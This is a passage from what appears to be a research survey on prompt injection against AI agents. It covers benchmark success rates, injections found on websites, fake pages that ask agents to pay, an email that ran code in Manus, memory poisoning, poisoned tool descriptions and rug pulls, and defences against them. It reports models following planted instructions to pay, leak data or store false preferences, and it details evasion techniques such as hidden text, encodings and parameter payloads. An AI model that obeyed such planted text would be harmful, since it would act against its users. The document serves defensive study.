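At the Arena's rate for Opus 4.5 (*p* = 0.005), 100 attempts give a chance of at least one success of 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. At the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro (*p* = 0.085), ten attempts give a chance of about 59%.

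There are good reasons to doubt that attempts are independent. Attempts against the same assistant meet the same model, tools and safeguards, and some scenarios may be nearly impossible to exploit however often the attacker tries. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. Suppose, to simplify, that attacks never work in the other 24 and work equally often in each of the 13. If attempts were spread evenly across all 37, the success rate in the 13 would have to be about 1.4% to give an average of 0.5%. A hundred attempts at a scenario picked at random would then have about a 27% chance of succeeding at least once, instead of 39%, and no number of attempts could raise that chance above about 35%. However, an attacker who sees why one message failed can write a better one, which raises the chance of success.

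Gray Swan's benchmarks provide real measurements for comparison. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for Opus 4.5 after one, ten and 100 attempts. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports results for two later models after one and 15.

| Model | Success in one attempt | Success within several attempts | What the formula predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
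| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

The formula overestimates every time, and by a wide margin at 100 attempts. Even so, a model that resisted 95% of single attacks failed in most cases when the attacker had 100 tries.

In the Arena, the total number of successes against each model rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts, so participants as a group did not run out of working attacks, and their average success rate did not climb steadily. For several models, the success rate increased at some point between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, perhaps because somebody found a better technique. Attempts may not have been independent, since the total pools hundreds of people and dozens of scenarios, and one easy scenario that people broke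 repeatedly would also produce a straight line. The trend also can't be used to calculate the chance that an attacker with one particular target will ever succeed.

The calculation is simpler for an attacker who doesn't care which victim is compromised. If the attacker sends a message to 10,000 assistants and it works on 0.5% of them on average, the expected number of successes is 50, whether or not the outcomes are independent. The real rate would probably be lower for a message written without seeing the conversation, but sending it costs almost nothing.

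### Rates for current models

Attack success rates for the same model can differ a lot between tests. For Opus 4.5, the Arena's 0.5% is the share of all human attempts that led the agent to take a harmful action and conceal it. In Gray Swan's benchmark, a single attack that The Decoder describes as "very strong" has a 4.7% chance of working, and the chance that at least one of 100 such attacks works is 63%. In Anthropic's own browser tests, an automated attacker made up to 100 attempts in each environment and adapted as it went. Its attacks worked 8.0% of the time against the model alone and 1.4% of the time against the model with Anthropic's improved safeguards. Both figures are rates for individual attacks, so the difference between the 1.4% and the 63% is not evidence of progress.

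Gray Swan held further rounds of the Arena in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The newer scenarios focus on irreversible harm, such as destroying data or sending money.

#### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Anthropic's results for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 come from a benchmark it developed with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI. TechFeed describes it as 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and computer use, with 1,130 attack patterns. It replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models had scored almost perfectly. The figures for Opus 4.5 appear to come from the older benchmark, so the fall from 4.7% to 0.2% for a single attempt probably reflects the change of benchmark as well as the change of model. The fall from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5 within 15 attempts is a fairer comparison.

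Anthropic also reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. This result applies to Anthropic's own software, and a firm that runs the model in a different scaffold may not get the same protection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, states that the new model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every reported injection test. It also warns that the new model is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which its *Announcements* page dates to 9 November 2026.

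Comparable figures from OpenAI and Google are harder to find. By March 2026, VentureBeat was singling out one developer for publishing prompt injection figures. Third-party tests partly fill the gap for older models. The Decoder reports that attacks on Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded up to 92% of the time against rivals of Opus 4.5 such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. In the Arena's replays, Gemini 3 Pro was much more resistant than its predecessor. Neither result is much evidence about the models that OpenAI and Google offer now. A customer cannot tell whether a developer that publishes nothing has worse models or has simply chosen to keep its results private.

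#### Reflection AI's tests of open models

Reflection AI released Beam, its first open-weight model, with a technical report that compares it with ten others. To test injection attacks on tool-using agents, the company adapted the widely used AgentDojo benchmark and a newer one, AgentDyn. Each AgentDojo episode pairs an ordinary user task with an instruction that the testers have planted in a tool result, such as a request in an email to forward a security code. The benchmark separately records whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it followed the planted instruction. Reflection AI ran the models in its own scaffold, so its rates are not comparable with other published AgentDojo results.

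The table gives the share of attacked episodes in which the planted instruction succeeded, with no defence switched on. The AgentDojo version had 949 episodes per model, and the AgentDyn version had 560.

| Model | AgentDojo version | AgentDyn version |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.9% | 2.3% |
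| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 1.2% | 4.6% |
| Muse Glimmer | 3.0% | 17.0% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9% | 10.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 38.6% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 45.4% |

Attack success rates vary widely among current models, which matters to a firm choosing one for its assistant. A low rate can also reflect a model's failure to act at all. Reflection AI gives this as a partial explanation for the low rate of Nemotron 3 Ultra, which completed only 61% of the ordinary tasks in the AgentDojo version when nobody was attacking it.

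Every episode used the same message, which posed as the user and never changed in response to the model. The zeros at the top of the table therefore mean only that one known attack failed. A short written policy in the scaffold cut even Inkling 1T's rate from 43.4% to 1.1%, but neither figure measures how well an attacker who had read the policy would do.

Gray Swan tested Beam against that kind of persistence using Shade, an automated attacker that made up to 200 attempts in each of 85 situations taken from real agent sessions. Individual attempts rarely succeeded, but Reflection AI acknowledges that a persistent search could still find a working attack in most scenarios. Beam's 3.1% is also accurate and may be more useful to a user worried about bulk email, but the Shade result is more relevant to someone facing a determined attacker.

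### Injections on the public web

Khodayari and colleagues searched for injections already published online. Their main source was the web archive Common Crawl, from which they processed 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts, collected in October 2025. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 285 hosts, or about one host in 87,000. Searches of two other databases of internet-connected machines brought the total to about 15,400. The true number is probably higher, since the team could find only injections that used phrases on its list.

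Most of these injections had purposes other than theft. In the Common Crawl sample, site operators had written 81% of the injections themselves, often to protect their content from AI crawlers or to detect bots. The most common template was an instruction to return random numbers. Around 1,500 of the full set were meant to improve somebody's reputation, for example by instructing models to treat a page as the authoritative source on its subject. About 70% of the injections were in parts of the page that a browser does not display.

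The researchers then ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised such pages. Smaller models complied at most 8% of the time, when the scaffold had stripped the page to plain text. When the scaffold kept the page's structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%, presumably because the structure showed that the instruction came from a comment or a header. Obeying an instruction when writing a summary is also much less serious than making a payment.

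Other companies have found a smaller number of plainly malicious pages. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) covers scans by Google and the security firm Forcepoint. Google measured a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026, but that figure doesn't show how many there were. Neither company found sophisticated coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and suspected organised tooling. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes some of Forcepoint's examples, including instructions to delete files and to send $5,000 through PayPal. Forcepoint's researcher considered the PayPal text ready for immediate use, which shows what its author intended but not whether any agent sent the money.

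#### Pages that ask agents to pay

The clearest attempt at theft became public in July 2026. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a website that posed as the documentation for a Python software library. Its owner filled the page with search terms so that an agent looking for help with a programming error would find it. The owner also used text outside the visible area to tell the agent that buying a $3 licence key would fix the error, and the page gave details for paying by card or in cryptocurrency. The key was fake. The site showed human visitors the same demand, so the scam did not depend entirely on agents.

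Zscaler built an agent with browsing and payment tools and no spending limit, then ran it on the page in a sandbox with no real money. Four of the 26 models Zscaler tested made the payment: two versions of Meta's Llama, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. This 15% is a share of models, so it can't be compared with the Arena's figure, which is a share of attempts.

The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received some payments, but SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* confirms that none matched the small amount the page requested. Zscaler suggests that the attacker may have used the wallet in earlier frauds. A Zscaler research director told SC Media that the low price may be deliberate, because a payment of a few dollars is unlikely to trigger a fraud alert or exceed an agent's spending limit. This is plausible, and the low price would also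 make successful attacks hard to notice.

Zscaler found a second site that imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The site contained hidden instructions for models to rank it first. Nearly all the models resisted, but two accepted the site as legitimate. GPT-5.4 did so when the agent had other web sources but not the real address, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when it saw the fake page alone. No model was fooled when Zscaler supplied the real site for comparison, as *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) also reports. Developers of payment agents can apply this finding by supplying trusted addresses in advance.

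Within days, OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an incident-monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, overstated these findings. It states that the two campaigns resulted in "financial losses", but Zscaler's account shows only that criminals published the pages and that some models would have paid. Anyone counting incidents from the monitor would therefore record a theft that nobody has demonstrated.

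#### Criminal interest in August 2026

In *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Underhill (2026) reported on 13 August that criminals were developing tools for attacking agents through indirect prompt injection. The security company Bitsight followed discussion on 16 underground forums from February to August. Combined mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and MCP rose 67% over that period, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026). That count includes mentions of AI agents in general, which criminals also discuss as hacking tools. The rise is evidence of growing interest, but it gives little indication of how many injections criminals have carried out.

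### The email that ran code in Manus

A case from autumn 2026 shows an injection working in a commercial product. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes how researchers at Salt Labs tested Manus, an AI agent that can connect to a user's Gmail account. They first sent an email with hidden instructions, which Manus recognised as malicious and reported to the user. Salt Labs concluded from the agent's behaviour that it had begun to follow the instructions before a security mechanism interrupted it.

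The researchers then looked for a version of the attack that the mechanism would not detect in time. They disguised a small, harmless program in an unusual encoding and put it in an email. Manus decoded the content, apparently to display it, and in doing so ran the program on the server where the agent was working. It warned the user only after the program had run.

The attack succeeded against a real product, but the attackers were researchers whose program did no damage. They reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme, and it has since been fixed. A test that measured only whether Manus could detect the email would have counted this as a successful defence, because the warning did appear. But a criminal's program in the same email could have been running before the user read the warning.

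## Memory poisoning: how one exposure affects later sessions

An injected email normally loses its effect when the session ends, because the agent starts the next session with a fresh context. But if the agent has saved a note of the email's contents, the attacker gets another chance each time the scaffold retrieves that note. In tests, a single hostile message has influenced from none to nearly half of an agent's later tasks. The share depends on how the memory works, which model reads it and how much else is stored there.

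### From one email to every later invoice

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that fits the office assistant. An email falsely claims that the user wants her outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory may believe the email and leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may store the false preference and apply it to every later invoice.

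The attack has four steps: exposure, writing, retrieval and action. On Monday, the assistant reads the email while checking the inbox (exposure). When the session ends, its memory software saves a note that the user wants invoices copied to that address (writing). On Thursday, she asks the assistant to bill a client, and the scaffold finds the note because it is about invoices (retrieval). The assistant then copies the attacker on the bill (action). The attack fails if any step fails, but the attacker doesn't have to do anything after sending the email.

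Yang and colleagues write this cycle as two equations. Let *M*ₜ be the contents of memory after session *t*, *τ*ₜ the record of that session (the request, the tool calls, their results and the answer), and *x*ₜ the user's request. Then

*M*ₜ = *U*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *τ*ₜ)

*c*ₜ = *ρ*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ)

*U* is the memory system's write operation, which may include extracting facts, summarising or merging notes. *ρ* is its search, and *c*ₜ is the text the search returns, which the scaffold adds to the user's request. The attacker adds one passage to one tool result in one session. The record of that session still shows that the passage came from a tool, but *U* may discard that information.

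An agent can write to its long-term memory without being asked to. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four ways that text gets there. An agent may obey an explicit instruction to save something, or follow a standing policy in its system prompt, often one as vague as saving whatever seems important. It may summarise a conversation that has grown too long for the context and keep the summary. Some agents also turn a completed task into a reusable procedure. Unless there is an explicit instruction, the model decides what is worth keeping, so an attacker can succeed with a plausible statement that contains no command.

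Once the false preference is in memory, it can reach later sessions in two ways. Yang and colleagues call it persistence when the scaffold retrieves an entry written in the original session, and propagation when it retrieves a later entry that also contains the poison. For example, the record of Thursday's session shows the assistant copying the attacker's address on a bill, and the memory system may turn that into a new note about how the user likes clients billed. The agent's own action then becomes evidence for the false preference, and the new note doesn't mention the email.

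### How much access the attacker needs

Early research on memory poisoning assumed an attacker with more access than a stranger who can only email the user. AgentPoison (2024) required direct write access to the agent's memory or to the documents it searches. MINJA (2025) required only the ability to send the agent queries as a user does. Torres, Shrestha and Misra consider both requirements impractical for a personal assistant because the attacker would need the user's login (*When Agents Remember Too Much*, 2026).

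Their objection is weaker where people share an assistant. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, point to workplace agents that serve everyone in a chat channel and keep one memory for the whole channel. Any member, or anyone who takes over a member's account, can talk to such an agent and affect what it later tells the others. Wang and colleagues designed an attack that works through conversation and survives the extraction and rewriting that many memory systems carry out before saving anything. It succeeded up to 95% of the time. (The name is not unique: Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, present an unrelated benchmark, which is most useful for its results on defences.)

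Torres and colleagues tested a weaker attacker, who can only send emails and calendar invitations to an office assistant. In one example, the attacker sends an email claiming that a colleague has a new address, and the assistant later sends that colleague's mail to the attacker. Across five memory systems and four models, the assistants stored about 98% of the hostile messages, and the planted memory later changed their behaviour about 60% of the time.

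The later request in these tests was always one the attacker had targeted, so the 60% doesn't measure how often ordinary work would trigger the attack. Yang and colleagues built MemoryDojo to measure that.

### What MemoryDojo measures

MemoryDojo consists of 155 trajectories, each a series of tasks that an agent carries out with the same memory. The tasks come from AgentDojo and cover four domains: office work, travel, banking and Slack messages. In 93 trajectories, all the tasks belong to one domain. Another 31 mix the domains, and the remaining 31 repeat the mixed ones with about 50 old conversations already in memory.

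In the main tests, the researchers add a hostile passage to one tool result in the first session and do not intervene again. The attacker's goal might be a $10 transfer to a particular account or a recommendation for a particular hotel. The researchers then count the tasks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, including only later sessions, so any effect has to come through memory.

The tests covered five open-source memory systems, mainly with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent's model. A-MEM keeps linked notes on whole sessions. Graphiti breaks sessions into a network of people, things and their relations. Letta has searchable archives and a small core memory that is always in the model's context. Mem0 extracts separate facts, while Memora stores facts with links to the conversations they came from.

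Yang and colleagues first tried plain hostile passages. They then had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrite the passages over several rounds, using a description of the memory system and results from a separate simulated environment. An attacker would have to know or guess which memory system the target uses to do the same, so the optimised passages represent a well-prepared attacker. The table gives the results in the single-domain trajectories.

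| Memory system | Stored after the first session | Retrieved in later tasks | Acted on when retrieved | Acted on, as a share of all later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.9% | 93.4% | 47.1% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | 100.0% | 30.6% | 30.4% | 9.3% |
| Letta | 95.7% | 72.2% | 64.1% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 77.4% | 71.7% | 29.3% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 98.9% | 92.8% | 32.1% | 29.8% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. For A-MEM, 0.934 × 0.471 = 0.440, so one hostile passage in the first session affected 44% of what the agent did afterwards.

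Graphiti stored the poisoned text every time but showed the smallest effect in later sessions. The researchers inspected one banking run that used a plain passage and found that Graphiti had kept the hostile text word for word. However, its search returns only short facts about relations, and those facts left the attack out. Ranking memory systems by the number of poisoned entries they stored would therefore have given the wrong order. Graphiti wasn't designed as a defence, and a developer who changed its search to return full text might lose the protection without noticing.

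The effect of the poison also depends on the model. With GLM-5.3 Flash, Letta retrieved the poison in every later task, but the agent acted on it in only 15% of them. With GPT-5.4 mini, Memora's share of affected tasks rose from 29.8% to 48.7%, even though the researchers had optimised the passages against Luna. A-MEM and Memora did badly with all four models tested, and Graphiti had the lowest rate with each.

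### Why a one-session test can mislead

Ordinary injection tests measure whether the agent obeys hostile text in the session where the text appears. Yang and colleagues recorded that too, so readers can compare each passage's immediate and later effects.

| Memory system | Success in the first session, plain → optimised | Later tasks affected, plain → optimised |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 25.3% → 19.4% | 21.0% → 44.0% |
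| Graphiti | 23.1% → 4.3% | 7.8% → 9.3% |
| Letta | 24.2% → 25.8% | 15.3% → 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 21.0% → 9.7% | 7.9% → 21.0% |
| Memora | 23.1% → 24.7% | 20.4% → 29.8% |

With A-MEM, Graphiti and Mem0, the optimised passages succeeded less often in the first session, so a developer who looked only at that session would have concluded that they were weaker. With Mem0, immediate success fell by more than half, while the share of later tasks affected more than doubled. This is not very surprising, because the optimiser selected passages for their effect on later tasks. But an attacker who wants every invoice for the next six months would also prioritise later tasks, since conspicuous success on the first day gains them nothing.

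A one-session test can also overstate the risk. When GPT-5.4 mini ran with Graphiti, the optimised passages succeeded in 50.5% of first sessions but 0.3% of later tasks. Testing only the first session would have made that combination look like one of the most dangerous in the study.

Some of the optimised attacks made the agent worse at ordinary tasks, which a user might notice. The share it completed correctly fell from 69% to 54% with Letta and from 72% to 61% with A-MEM. With Memora the share rose, so users can't rely on a drop in performance to reveal an attack.

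### What happens when the memory is already full

Starting with an empty memory and sticking to one kind of work, as the single-domain trajectories do, both help the attacker. When Yang and colleagues mixed the domains, the poison mostly affected the kind of task it was written for. With A-MEM, it reached 22.3% of later tasks in the target domain and 3.5% of tasks in the others. The effect also faded with time in four of the systems. The exception was Letta, where the effect stayed at about 15% even more than 30 tasks later, which fits with Letta showing the core memory in every session.

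Filling the memory with old conversations first weakened the attack much further, because the planted note had to compete with hundreds of harmless messages. Memora retrieved the poison in 44% of later tasks, down from 74% without the history, and the agent acted on it in 5.3% of all later tasks. With Letta, the rate at which the agent acted on the poison fell to zero. Yang and colleagues suggest that Letta's existing memories affected which new information it promoted to core memory.

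The attack success rate was 5.3% per later task, but at least one attack succeeded in 45% of the Memora trajectories. These trajectories have about 21 later tasks on average, so the per-task rate works out at roughly one harmful action per trajectory. The harmful actions were concentrated in some trajectories, with an average of about two and a half in each trajectory that had any. If these were the office assistant's tasks, the firm could use the per-task rate to see how much of its work was affected, while the 45% would be closer to its chance of having any damage to repair.

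### OpenClaw and Claude Code

Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026), in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, tested two deployed agents, OpenClaw (an open-source personal agent) and Anthropic's Claude Code. In their tests, a user asks the agent an ordinary question about text, an image or a PDF in which the attacker has hidden a rule. For example, the rule might tell the agent to invite a certain account to every calendar event it creates. On average, OpenClaw wrote the rule to memory in 73.7% of trials and Claude Code did so in 66.9%.

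Those figures are rates of writing to memory, so they shouldn't be compared with A-MEM's 44%. The nearest equivalent in MemoryDojo is the share of passages stored, which was between 77% and 100%. Even that comparison is loose. Huang and colleagues' hidden text includes an explicit request to remember the rule, and the agent decides whether to comply, whereas MemoryDojo's memory systems process every session when it ends. The models also differ. Huang and colleagues ran both agents on DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3-Max models, so the Claude Code result doesn't show how Claude Code behaves when it runs on Claude.

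They also measured how often the leak happened in a new session once the rule was in memory. With a request that again suited the attack, it happened in 55.5% of trials on OpenClaw and 81.7% on Claude Code. Claude Code's second figure can be higher than its first because these trials started with memory already poisoned.

OpenClaw stored the rule 99.4% of the time when it came as plain text, 67.2% when it came from a PDF and 54.5% when it came from an image. Huang and colleagues think this is because text goes straight into the task, while the agent has to open a PDF or image with a tool and is more likely to treat the result as untrusted. If so, pasting an email into the chat may be riskier than letting the agent fetch it.

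Dash and colleagues measured much lower storage rates for OpenClaw using GPT-OSS-120B. It stored the poison in only 18.3% of attacks that explicitly told it to remember something, and in 34.3% on average across five kinds of attack. HERMES, an agent from Nous Research, stored it in 66.7% on average across six kinds. Once stored, the poison influenced a later session in 17.4% of cases on OpenClaw and 64.7% on HERMES, an even larger gap. Multiplying the storage and influence rates for each kind of attack, then averaging, gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES.

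Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to the agents' design. HERMES saves memories more freely and puts them into the system prompt at the start of each session. OpenClaw retrieves memories only when it decides to search for them. The features that make HERMES vulnerable are also meant to make it better at long projects, so a developer can't simply remove them.

### Cases outside the laboratory

In February 2026, Microsoft's Defender security researchers published a blog post on manipulating AI memory for profit, which they called "AI Recommendation Poisoning". The practice aims to change what an assistant recommends. If an agent saved one of the reputation-boosting instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found on web pages, the instruction could affect a recommendation weeks later, when the user has no reason to connect it with the page. The office assistant might favour one supplier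 over another, which does less damage than a stolen payment but is harder to notice.

Dash and colleagues list the Microsoft report as one of three real-world incidents. The other two involve Google's Gemini, reported by the security researcher Johann Rehberger in 2025, and Amazon Bedrock, reported by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 the same year. Because these two reports came from security researchers, they are better evidence that the products were vulnerable than that criminals were exploiting them.

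Torres and colleagues cite a case that did have victims. According to a TechCrunch report from June 2026, hackers took over Instagram accounts by tricking Meta's AI support chatbot into giving them access. That attack appears to have worked within a conversation, so it is closer to direct prompt injection than to memory poisoning. (Malicious skills can rewrite an agent's stored instructions as well, which has a similar effect but comes through the tool supply chain.)

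Memory poisoning may be more common than these few cases suggest. A firm that found a wrong address on an invoice, for example, would probably suspect a typing error or a stolen password before a note its assistant had saved months earlier.

### Filtering what gets written

The obvious defence is to check each note before saving it. Gao and colleagues tested a range of defences on 1,227 cases with ten models. They measured how often the agent's final response matched what the attacker wanted, and how often the agent answered correctly when not under attack.

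They also distinguished three kinds of attack. In the simplest, the attacker plants one plainly false record, such as a fake new address for a company system. In a split attack, several records look harmless individually and mislead the agent only when it retrieves them together. In a dormant attack, the record has no effect until a particular situation arises, such as preparing the end-of-month report.

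| Defence | Correct answers with no attack | All attacks | Single false record | Split across records | Dormant record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 62.6% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Consistency check before writing | 93.7% | 20.1% | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Language model judges each write | 93.8% | 17.8% | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Favouring reliable sources at retrieval | 94.0% | 52.4% | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
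| Combined defences | 93.8% | 10.7% | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |
| Standard perplexity filter | 61.3% | 58.6% | 50.5% | 45.2% | 68.8% |

Checking records for consistency before writing them to memory cut successful attacks by about two thirds and reduced correct answers by less than one percentage point. It nearly eliminated attacks that used a single false record but left more than a fifth of the other two kinds. Checking notes individually does little against an attack split across several of them. For example, the office assistant might learn in March that a supplier has a second bank account, in April that payments to that account clear faster, and in May what the account number is. Any of these could be true, and a filter strict enough to reject all three would also reject a lot of genuine business correspondence.

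A perplexity filter, which rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability, can be worse than no filter. The standard version stopped few attacks and made the agent get more than a third of ordinary tasks wrong. A version adapted by Gao and colleagues stopped many more attacks and caused far fewer errors.

Dash and colleagues tested four detectors built for prompt injection on memory attacks. PromptArmor, which asks a large language model to look for injections, did best, catching 67.7% of the attacks with false alarms on 1% of harmless material. DataFilter caught 23% and raised false alarms on 53%. All four were better at spotting explicit commands than plausible falsehoods. PromptArmor, for example, caught 84.4% of the commands and 42.5% of the falsehoods. Retraining or adapting three of the detectors for memory attacks helped modestly at best, and made PromptArmor slightly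 worse. In Torres and colleagues' tests, a version of PromptArmor running on ChatGPT caught 85% of messages written as orders but only 6% of those written as polite requests or statements of fact.

Torres and colleagues designed a stricter filter. One model scores each proposed note against a seven-point checklist, a fixed formula turns the scores into a decision, and a second model looks for signs that the attacker has manipulated the first. The filter cut the share of hostile notes saved to an average of 15% with GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 77% were still saved with Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. A firm that runs a small model to keep its mail private might therefore get little protection from this filter.

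### Recording where a note came from

If the scaffold had stored the false invoice preference with the note "from an email by an unknown sender", the assistant would have had a reason to doubt it. Dash and colleagues recommend, but did not test, recording each entry's origin so that a retrieval policy can demote or quarantine entries from untrusted sources.

The closest measurement comes from Gao and colleagues' defence that favours reliable sources at retrieval. It reduced split attacks from 51.7% to 17.0%, presumably because the agent no longer retrieved all the pieces together, but it had little effect against single and dormant records. Sources may therefore help most as one input to other checks, as in Torres and colleagues' filter.

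The scaffold has to record the origin of each statement, because a model can't reliably work out afterwards which part of a long context it came from. Summaries are a further problem because a memory system may merge a client's email, a web page and the user's own remarks into one note. Giving the note the trust level of its least reliable source would be safe but would downgrade much of what the user said. Keeping the statements apart avoids that, but saves less space than a merged summary.

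### Limiting what a note can authorise

A developer can also assume that false notes will get into memory and limit what the agent can do based on its notes. For example, the office assistant might use a remembered account number to fill in a draft payment, but need the user's confirmation before paying an account that appears only in its notes.

Huang and colleagues tested a version of this that relied on the model's cooperation. They put a safety reminder before and after the user's request, telling the agent not to save rules from outside material without confirmation and not to disclose information because of a stored rule without asking first. In the calendar tests, the instruction about saving cut Claude Code's writing rate from 83.3% to 6.7% for PDFs, but only from 96.7% to 84.4% for plain text. The instruction to ask first had almost no effect once the rule was in memory. The leak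 rate stayed at 96.7% on Claude Code and went from 97.8% to 96.7% on OpenClaw.

This result is stronger evidence against written reminders than against limiting what memory can authorise. A payment tool that rejects unfamiliar accounts in its own code would not depend on the model's judgment. Such a limit would require extra confirmations and would also restrict useful memories, because "pay suppliers on Thursdays" is also a stored instruction that leads to payments.

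### Checking again at retrieval

When the scaffold retrieves notes, it has access to the user's current request and the set of notes about to reach the model together, which a filter on writing does not. In Torres and colleagues' retrieval screen, a model checks each note against the current request and drops any that are irrelevant, contradict trusted information, or contain instructions from an untrusted source.

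Combined with their strictest writing filter, the screen cut the average attack success rate for the three larger models from about 60% without a defence to below 12%. It also made up for much of the filter's weakness with Llama, where the average was 20%. The defence only slightly reduced performance on a test that simulated a five-day working week. With A-MEM, a standard score for how closely the agent's answers matched the correct ones fell by 0.01 to 0.04 for most models. However, Torres and colleagues chose the weights in their formulas by intuition, and their attackers didn't know the defence existed. An attacker who knew about it could write messages to suit the checklist, so the 12% probably understates what a determined attacker would achieve.

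### Deleting and rolling back

Deletion works well when someone knows exactly what to delete. Gao and colleagues reran poisoned cases after removing the planted records from what the agent had retrieved, and between 89% and 96% of the corrupted responses became correct, depending on the kind of attack. But they knew which records to remove because they had planted them. The office assistant's owner would have to work backwards from an unfamiliar address on an invoice.

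Even if she finds and deletes the original note, the agent may still have copies of it. In MemoryDojo's tests of optimised passages with A-MEM, the agent retrieved only the original entries in 37% of the sessions where it retrieved poison. It retrieved both original entries and later copies in 50%, and only later copies in 13%. If someone had deleted the original entries just before each of those sessions, the agent would still have retrieved poison in 63% of them. The same calculation gives between 37% (Graphiti) and 54% (Letta) for the other memory systems. Deleting the original sooner would help more, because the agent would have had less time to make copies.

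The alternative is to restore the memory from before the attack. If the email arrived in session *t*₀, the firm would go back to *M*ₜ₀₋₁, the memory at the end of the previous session. That removes every copy in whatever form, along with everything legitimate the assistant has learned since. The firm could try to recover what was legitimate by running *U* again on the records of the sessions after *t*₀. However, if the assistant copied the attacker in on a bill during one of those sessions, its record contains the attacker's address, and replaying it could write the poison back. The firm would have to search the logs for the address and leave those sessions out too. It would also have to identify *t*₀, which is difficult if nothing recorded where the original note came from.

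An agent such as HERMES would need further checks, because it also turns completed tasks into procedures and revises them with use. Dash and colleagues warn that it treats each run without an error as confirmation that the procedure works. A billing procedure that sends copies to the attacker never produces an error, so the agent may build later revisions around that step and make other steps depend on it before anyone checks.

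## Hostile instructions in tool descriptions and skills

Tool descriptions are normally in the context before the user's request. Hostile instructions in one can therefore affect a session without the agent first saving them and the scaffold retrieving them, as a poisoned note requires. The model relies on tool descriptions to choose a tool and fill in its arguments, so it treats them as guidance. If the description of a currency converter includes a rule about payments, the model may follow that rule when the user asks it to pay an invoice, even though nobody has called the converter. The log would then show a payment through the firm's ordinary payment tool, and nothing would connect it to the converter.

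The term "tool poisoning" comes from the *MCP Security Notification* that the security company Invariant Labs published on 1 April 2025. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) credits Invariant Labs with the term, and *MCPXKIT* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces two related attacks, the rug pull and shadowing, to the same company. Other researchers have since used "tool poisoning" for different things, including plain impersonation of another tool, so success rates published under that name may not be comparable.

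### Tool poisoning

The attacker controls a server that the user has installed, and so writes its tool descriptions. The user may see a description once, in an approval dialog, and some applications show only the tool's name. The model receives the full description in every session.

Wang and colleagues tested two versions of this attack. In one, the user asks for something the poisoned tool appears to offer, such as the current time, and the tool's description leads the model to carry out a harmful action with another tool first. In the other, the description sets a rule for a class of tasks, such as anything involving files, and the user never has to mention the poisoned tool. In both versions, the model carries out the harmful action through a legitimate tool, so the call looks ordinary and uses permissions the user has already granted.

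Attackers can also hide hostile content in other parts of a tool's definition. Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, built a tool with a harmless description but put a request for the entire conversation, including passwords, in the description of its only parameter. Another of Rashidi's tools had default settings that, if the agent accepted them, switched off its sandbox, the restricted environment in which it runs code. A filter that looks for hostile instructions would miss such settings because they contain no instructions.

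### A description that changes after approval

In a rug pull, the attacker publishes a harmless tool, or takes over someone else's, and changes it after users have approved it. The next time the application fetches the list of tools, the server returns the tool under the same name with a different description. The model reads the new description as it read the old one, and the user sees nothing new unless the application asks for approval again.

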